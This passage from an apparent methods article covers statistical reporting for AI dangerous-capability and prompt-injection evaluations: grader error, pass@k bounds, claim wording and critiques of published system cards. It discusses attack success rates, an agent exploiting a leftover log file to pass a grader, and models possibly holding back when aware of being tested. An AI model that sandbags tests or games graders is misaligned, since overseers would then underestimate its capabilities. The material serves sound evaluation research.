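Recorded successes are usually few, so the evaluator can recheck all of them. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, but acknowledges that it could miss some cheating. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. It uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious transcripts for people to check, and found these reviewers more reliable when they had the intended solution. Running the same grader again is not an independent check because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, an answer that fools a grader once tends to fool it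 again, and to fool other graders too.

Failures also need checking. Anthropic says that a task with no success in 100 attempts is most often broken, and recommends confirming that a known correct solution passes the grader. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, then 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service test (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026).

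By rereading a random sample of recorded failures, an evaluator can account for missed successes in the upper bound. Suppose all 100 attempts at a task are recorded as failures, and an expert rereads 50 of them, chosen at random, and finds no missed success. The 5% error allowed by a 95% bound can be split equally between grading and sampling. With 97.5% confidence, at most five of the 100 attempts actually succeeded, and the 97.5% upper bound on p for five successes in 100 is 11.3%. The bound on pass@10 is therefore 70%, compared with 26% if the grader were perfect. If the expert reread all 100 transcripts and still found no missed success, the bound would return to 26%, assuming the expert makes no mistakes.

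When there are too many successes to recheck, the evaluator can correct the success rate instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard formula from medical testing,

corrected rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader passes and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. The correction has to come before the conversion to pass@k. With a recorded rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 1.1%, which lowers pass@100 on one task from 87% to 68%.

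This precision is misleading if the specificity is estimated from a small sample. Two false passes among 200 known failures are compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. Over that range, the corrected pass@100 runs from 0 to 88%, before allowing for error in the recorded rate or the sensitivity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor at telling successes from failures, because the correction's denominator is then close to zero.

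*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap to include the grader's error in the interval. In a capability evaluation, each bootstrap round would resample whole tasks, draw new values of sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and apply the correction. But if the checked sample contained no false passes, every draw gives a specificity of 100%, just as resampling an all-fail record always gives an interval of zero width. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the rates from beta distributions that allow for unseen errors. With only 48 checked items in each of the two groups it compared, its interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 points.

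The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every task, but the loopholes in CVE-Bench show that error rates can differ between tasks. The checked sample should therefore come from the same tasks and the same model as the result it corrects, and the evaluator should still recheck any success that the claim depends on.

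## Turning an interval into a capability claim

A defensible capability claim has to include the test conditions, because the same interval can support a strong claim or none at all depending on how the evaluator ran the test. An upper bound of 10% on success within ten attempts is reassuring if attackers would get ten attempts with a similar setup, but it means almost nothing if they would get a thousand attempts with a better one.

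### What a claim has to state

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Observed best, pass@k on the tested tasks, pass@k on new tasks, or a top score | Each needs a different interval |
| Attempts | Number run (n), number granted to the attacker (k) and the stopping rule | Pass@12 is much less certain from 16 attempts than from 160 |
| Setup | Prompts, tools, scaffold, token limit and safeguards, and how the evaluator chose them | Tuning on the test tasks inflates the result |
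| Task sampling | Where the tasks came from and how the evaluator selected them | Hand-picked tasks do not represent tasks in general |
| Grader | Success criteria, error rates and which transcripts people reread | More attempts bring more false successes |
| Interval method | Name, confidence level, and one-sided or two-sided | Some common methods fail near 0% |
| Assumptions | Independence, and any distribution fitted to the data | The interval can be wrong if they fail |
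| Decision threshold | The result that would change the conclusion, and when the evaluator chose it | A threshold chosen afterwards can fit any result |

Evaluators rarely list the assumption that the model tries as hard in a test as it would for an attacker. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how awareness of being tested changed Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior in the company's alignment audits. A review of the model's internal activity linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. These audits did not measure dangerous capabilities, but if a model held back in a capability test, every upper bound from that test would be too low.

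Evaluators should also keep a record of every attempt, because a summary often cannot be converted into a different quantity later. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined published attack success rates and had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

### Methods and the wording they support

| Situation | Method | Strongest wording |
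|---|---|---|
| Some successes at one task, n at least k | Exact binomial interval, converted to pass@k | "The chance of success at this task within k attempts is between X and Y" |
| No successes at one task | Exact upper bound | "The chance of success at this task within k attempts is at most X" |
| Many randomly chosen tasks | Exact interval for the share solved, with k attempts at each | "Averaged over tasks of this kind, the chance of success within k attempts is between X and Y" |
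| Graded scores | Learned-Miller–DeStefano bands | "At least half of all sets of k attempts would reach a score of X" |
| k larger than n | Beta-binomial forecast with resampled tasks, next to the range that needs no model | "X to Y if the fitted distribution is right, and V to W without it" |
| Best of several setups | Fresh attempts with the winning setup | "The chosen setup succeeds in X to Y of attempts" |
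| Low success under every setup | Largest of the setups' upper bounds | "No setup on this list succeeds in more than X of attempts" |
| Queries nobody has tested | Gumbel-tail forecast with a prediction interval | "If the tail is exponential, the worst of N similar queries succeeds X to Y of the time" |

Each of these wordings needs a confidence level and a description of the setup, and none justifies saying that the model "cannot" do a task.

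### A worked evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model would rarely enable an attacker to take over a small company's file server. The developer assumes that attackers get ten independent attempts at each network, use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and cannot fine-tune the model. The developer builds a pool of 200 simulated networks and, before testing, sets the threshold at an average pass@10 of 10% across the pool.

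The simplest design is to draw networks from the pool at random, allow ten attempts at each, and count how many networks the model takes over at least once. Each network drawn is then a single observation whose chance of counting as a success is the pool's average pass@10, so the exact binomial bound applies however much the networks differ in difficulty. The team can stop attempting a network after its first success, since further successes would not change the count.

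The number of networks needed depends on how many successes the team wants to tolerate. The last column of the table shows how often a model with a true average pass@10 of 2% would pass the test.

| Takeovers allowed | Networks needed | Maximum attempts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 290 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 460 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 610 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 760 | 93% |

The team chooses 61 networks and allows two takeovers. If attackers got 100 attempts instead of ten, the same design would need up to 6,100 attempts. To claim that pass@10 is below 10% on *each* of the 61 networks, the team would need 285 straight failures on every network, or 17,385 attempts in total.

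The team compares four scaffolds on 15 other networks and uses the best one, unchanged, in the real test. A scripted attack confirms that every test network is solvable and that the grader detects a success. Each attempt starts in a clean environment with a new secret file for the agent to retrieve. A person reads the transcript of every recorded success.

The grader records a success on three networks. On one, the agent found the secret in a log file that the environment should have deleted. The team fixes the fault and reruns all ten attempts at that network, as its plan requires, and they all fail. The other two takeovers are genuine, one on the second attempt and one on the ninth. With two takeovers in 61 networks, the 95% upper bound on average pass@10 is just under 10%, so the model passes. A third takeover would have raised the bound to 12.2%, and the team could not have made the model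 pass by adding more networks.

A weak report of this result would be:

> The model succeeded in only 0.3% of 601 attempts, which shows that it cannot take over company networks.

The percentage is correct, but it is the wrong quantity, because the claim concerns ten attempts at a network. The team also stopped at each first success, so the percentage is not a sound estimate of the success rate per attempt either. "Cannot" contradicts the two takeovers, and "company networks" covers much more than the pool. A sound report would be:

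> The model took over 2 of 61 simulated networks, chosen at random from a pool of 200, within ten attempts at each. With 95% confidence, its average chance of taking over a network in the pool within ten attempts is below 10%, the threshold set before testing. This result applies to attackers who use a scaffold no better than the one tested, spend at most 50 million tokens per attempt and cannot fine-tune the model.

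Even the sound version of the claim needs to describe the two networks that the model took over, because an average success rate of 10% could mean that the model takes over 20 of the 200 networks every time and never takes over the others. If both networks ran the same outdated backup software, for example, the model might be reliable against any company that uses it, and the team should test that separately.

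### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Published evaluations usually use far fewer attempts than this. OpenAI has reported pass@12 from 16 attempts for its hacking challenges. AISI often makes about ten attempts at a cyber range and reports how many succeeded, so readers can compute an exact interval.

Anthropic's practice varies widely between tests. The table shows some results from its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic released a successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

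| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 5 per flaw under each of two setups | Full exploit in 222 of 410 runs |
| Firefox 147 (exploits based on known crashes) | 5 for each of 50 crash categories | Full exploit in 245 of 250 runs |
| Simulated influence campaigns | 8 per scenario at each difficulty level | Median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 |
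| Prompt injection benchmark | 7,124 runs | Attack success of 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% within 1, 10 and 15 attempts |
| Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 200 for each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios |

The ExploitBench total does not determine the best-of-attempts result. Each flaw had ten runs, so the 222 successes could come from as few as 23 of the 41 flaws or from all of them. The total also combines two setups, one with a single uninterrupted attempt and one in which the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

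The precision of the Firefox result depends on whether the 250 runs were independent. If they were, the exact interval would be 95% to 99%. But if all five failures were in one crash category, the model would have solved 49 of 50 categories, and the interval for new categories would start at 89%. Even the categories may not be independent, because in every run the model could see all the crashes and choose which one to develop.

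The adaptive attack results are the most useful for judging a persistent attacker because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Adding software that looks for injected instructions cut the first by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the second by only 42%, from 31 scenarios to 18. The software therefore protects against an attacker with 200 attempts much less than the 78% drop suggests. With only 40 scenarios, the exact interval for 18 successes is 29% to 62%. This interval applies to new scenarios only if the attacker can practice on them too, since the attacking system had trained on these 40 against earlier Claude models.

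For the prompt injection benchmark, the text gives success rates at three values of k but no intervals. It also reports that the attacks succeeded in only five of the 7,124 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the exact interval for the single-attempt success rate would be 0.02% to 0.16%, a sevenfold range, and the rate for 15 attempts depends on the same five successes.

### Reporting standards and the 2025 criticism

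STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers most of the items in the checklist. For full credit, a report has to justify its choice of summary statistic, include an uncertainty measure and give the number of runs. It also has to state whether the evaluator set the "rule in" and "rule out" scores before the test. The standard grades only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can still get full marks.

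STREAM is less suited to best-of-attempts results. It lets evaluators who report a best-of-N score leave out the number of runs because N implies it. That is true only if n equals k, and OpenAI has reported pass@12 (k = 12) from 16 attempts (n = 16). In one of STREAM's examples of good reporting, an evaluator generates up to three more responses to questions with low initial scores. The number of attempts then depends on the results, so the standard formulas no longer apply. A best-of-attempts report should therefore always give n, k and the stopping rule separately.

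NIST guidance also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, so evaluators must say which tasks a claim covers. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous capability evaluations as a key part of companies' commitments under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for the code.

In 2025, critics objected that AI companies called their models safe without explaining why the test results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below its high-risk threshold and did not state what result would have changed that judgment. Critics also noted that Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as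 passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. The company later allowed only one attempt on such tasks.

Some reports are brief for legitimate reasons. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that details of biological tests could help someone misuse a model, and that companies write these reports under commercial time pressure. They propose that companies give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then vouch for them in the report. Thresholds and the number of attempts are rarely sensitive, so the risk of misuse would not excuse leaving them out.

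Anthropic's September card addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks and reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87. It concludes that the model may be able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and it applies safeguards on that assumption. The width of the interval matters less here because Anthropic is not using a low score to argue that the model is safe. The criticism still applies to the cyber results. Anthropic places the model in the lower of two risk tiers but defines the tiers in words, so a reader cannot tell what exploit score would move it to the higher one.

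### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. A confidence interval addresses neither condition, since it covers only random variation.

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient got a single response. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try would produce at least one success in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

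If two evaluations allowed different numbers of attempts and their logs are complete, an analyst can compare them by estimating both success rates at the smaller k. Estimating both at the larger k would require extrapolating beyond the attempts in the smaller log. Reporting rates at several values of k is better still, because the ranking can change as k grows. An attack with a small chance of success on every request can overtake one that always succeeds on a few requests and fails on the rest.

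Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% across most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with randomness because successes spread to more requests. In another test, they sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries, although a different grader judged the results. New attacks should therefore have to beat simple repetition with the same number of tries.

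The requests must also represent the same kind of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities in a widely used set clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on the other nine would not show that the model is unsafe.

Using the same grader for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. In one example, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, these figures are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe. Small differences in false-positive rates matter more for best-of-attempts results. With rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, two models that never give a harmful answer would have measured success rates of 10%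 and 39% at k = 100. Evaluators should therefore check the grader separately on each model's answers.

These conditions make it hard to compare results from different companies. OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Both benchmarks contain about 1,800 prompt injections, but the results would show that Fable 5.1 is eight times as resistant only if the evaluations used the same attacks, the same weighting of scenarios, equivalent safeguards and graders with similar error rates. Anthropic warns that models do worse when the attacks came from competitions that targeted them, and it excludes such models from its comparison. Its safeguards also passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, so the 1.0% describes the whole product rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

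Comparisons within the card are more reliable. Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts on the same benchmark, and both models had the same kind of safeguards. But shared conditions do not remove sampling error. In a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets and Mythos 5 got it on 13, which Anthropic describes as a step up. Even if Mythos 5.1 solved the same 13 targets and four more, the difference could be chance. When two equally capable models differ on four targets, all four differences favor the same model one time in eight.
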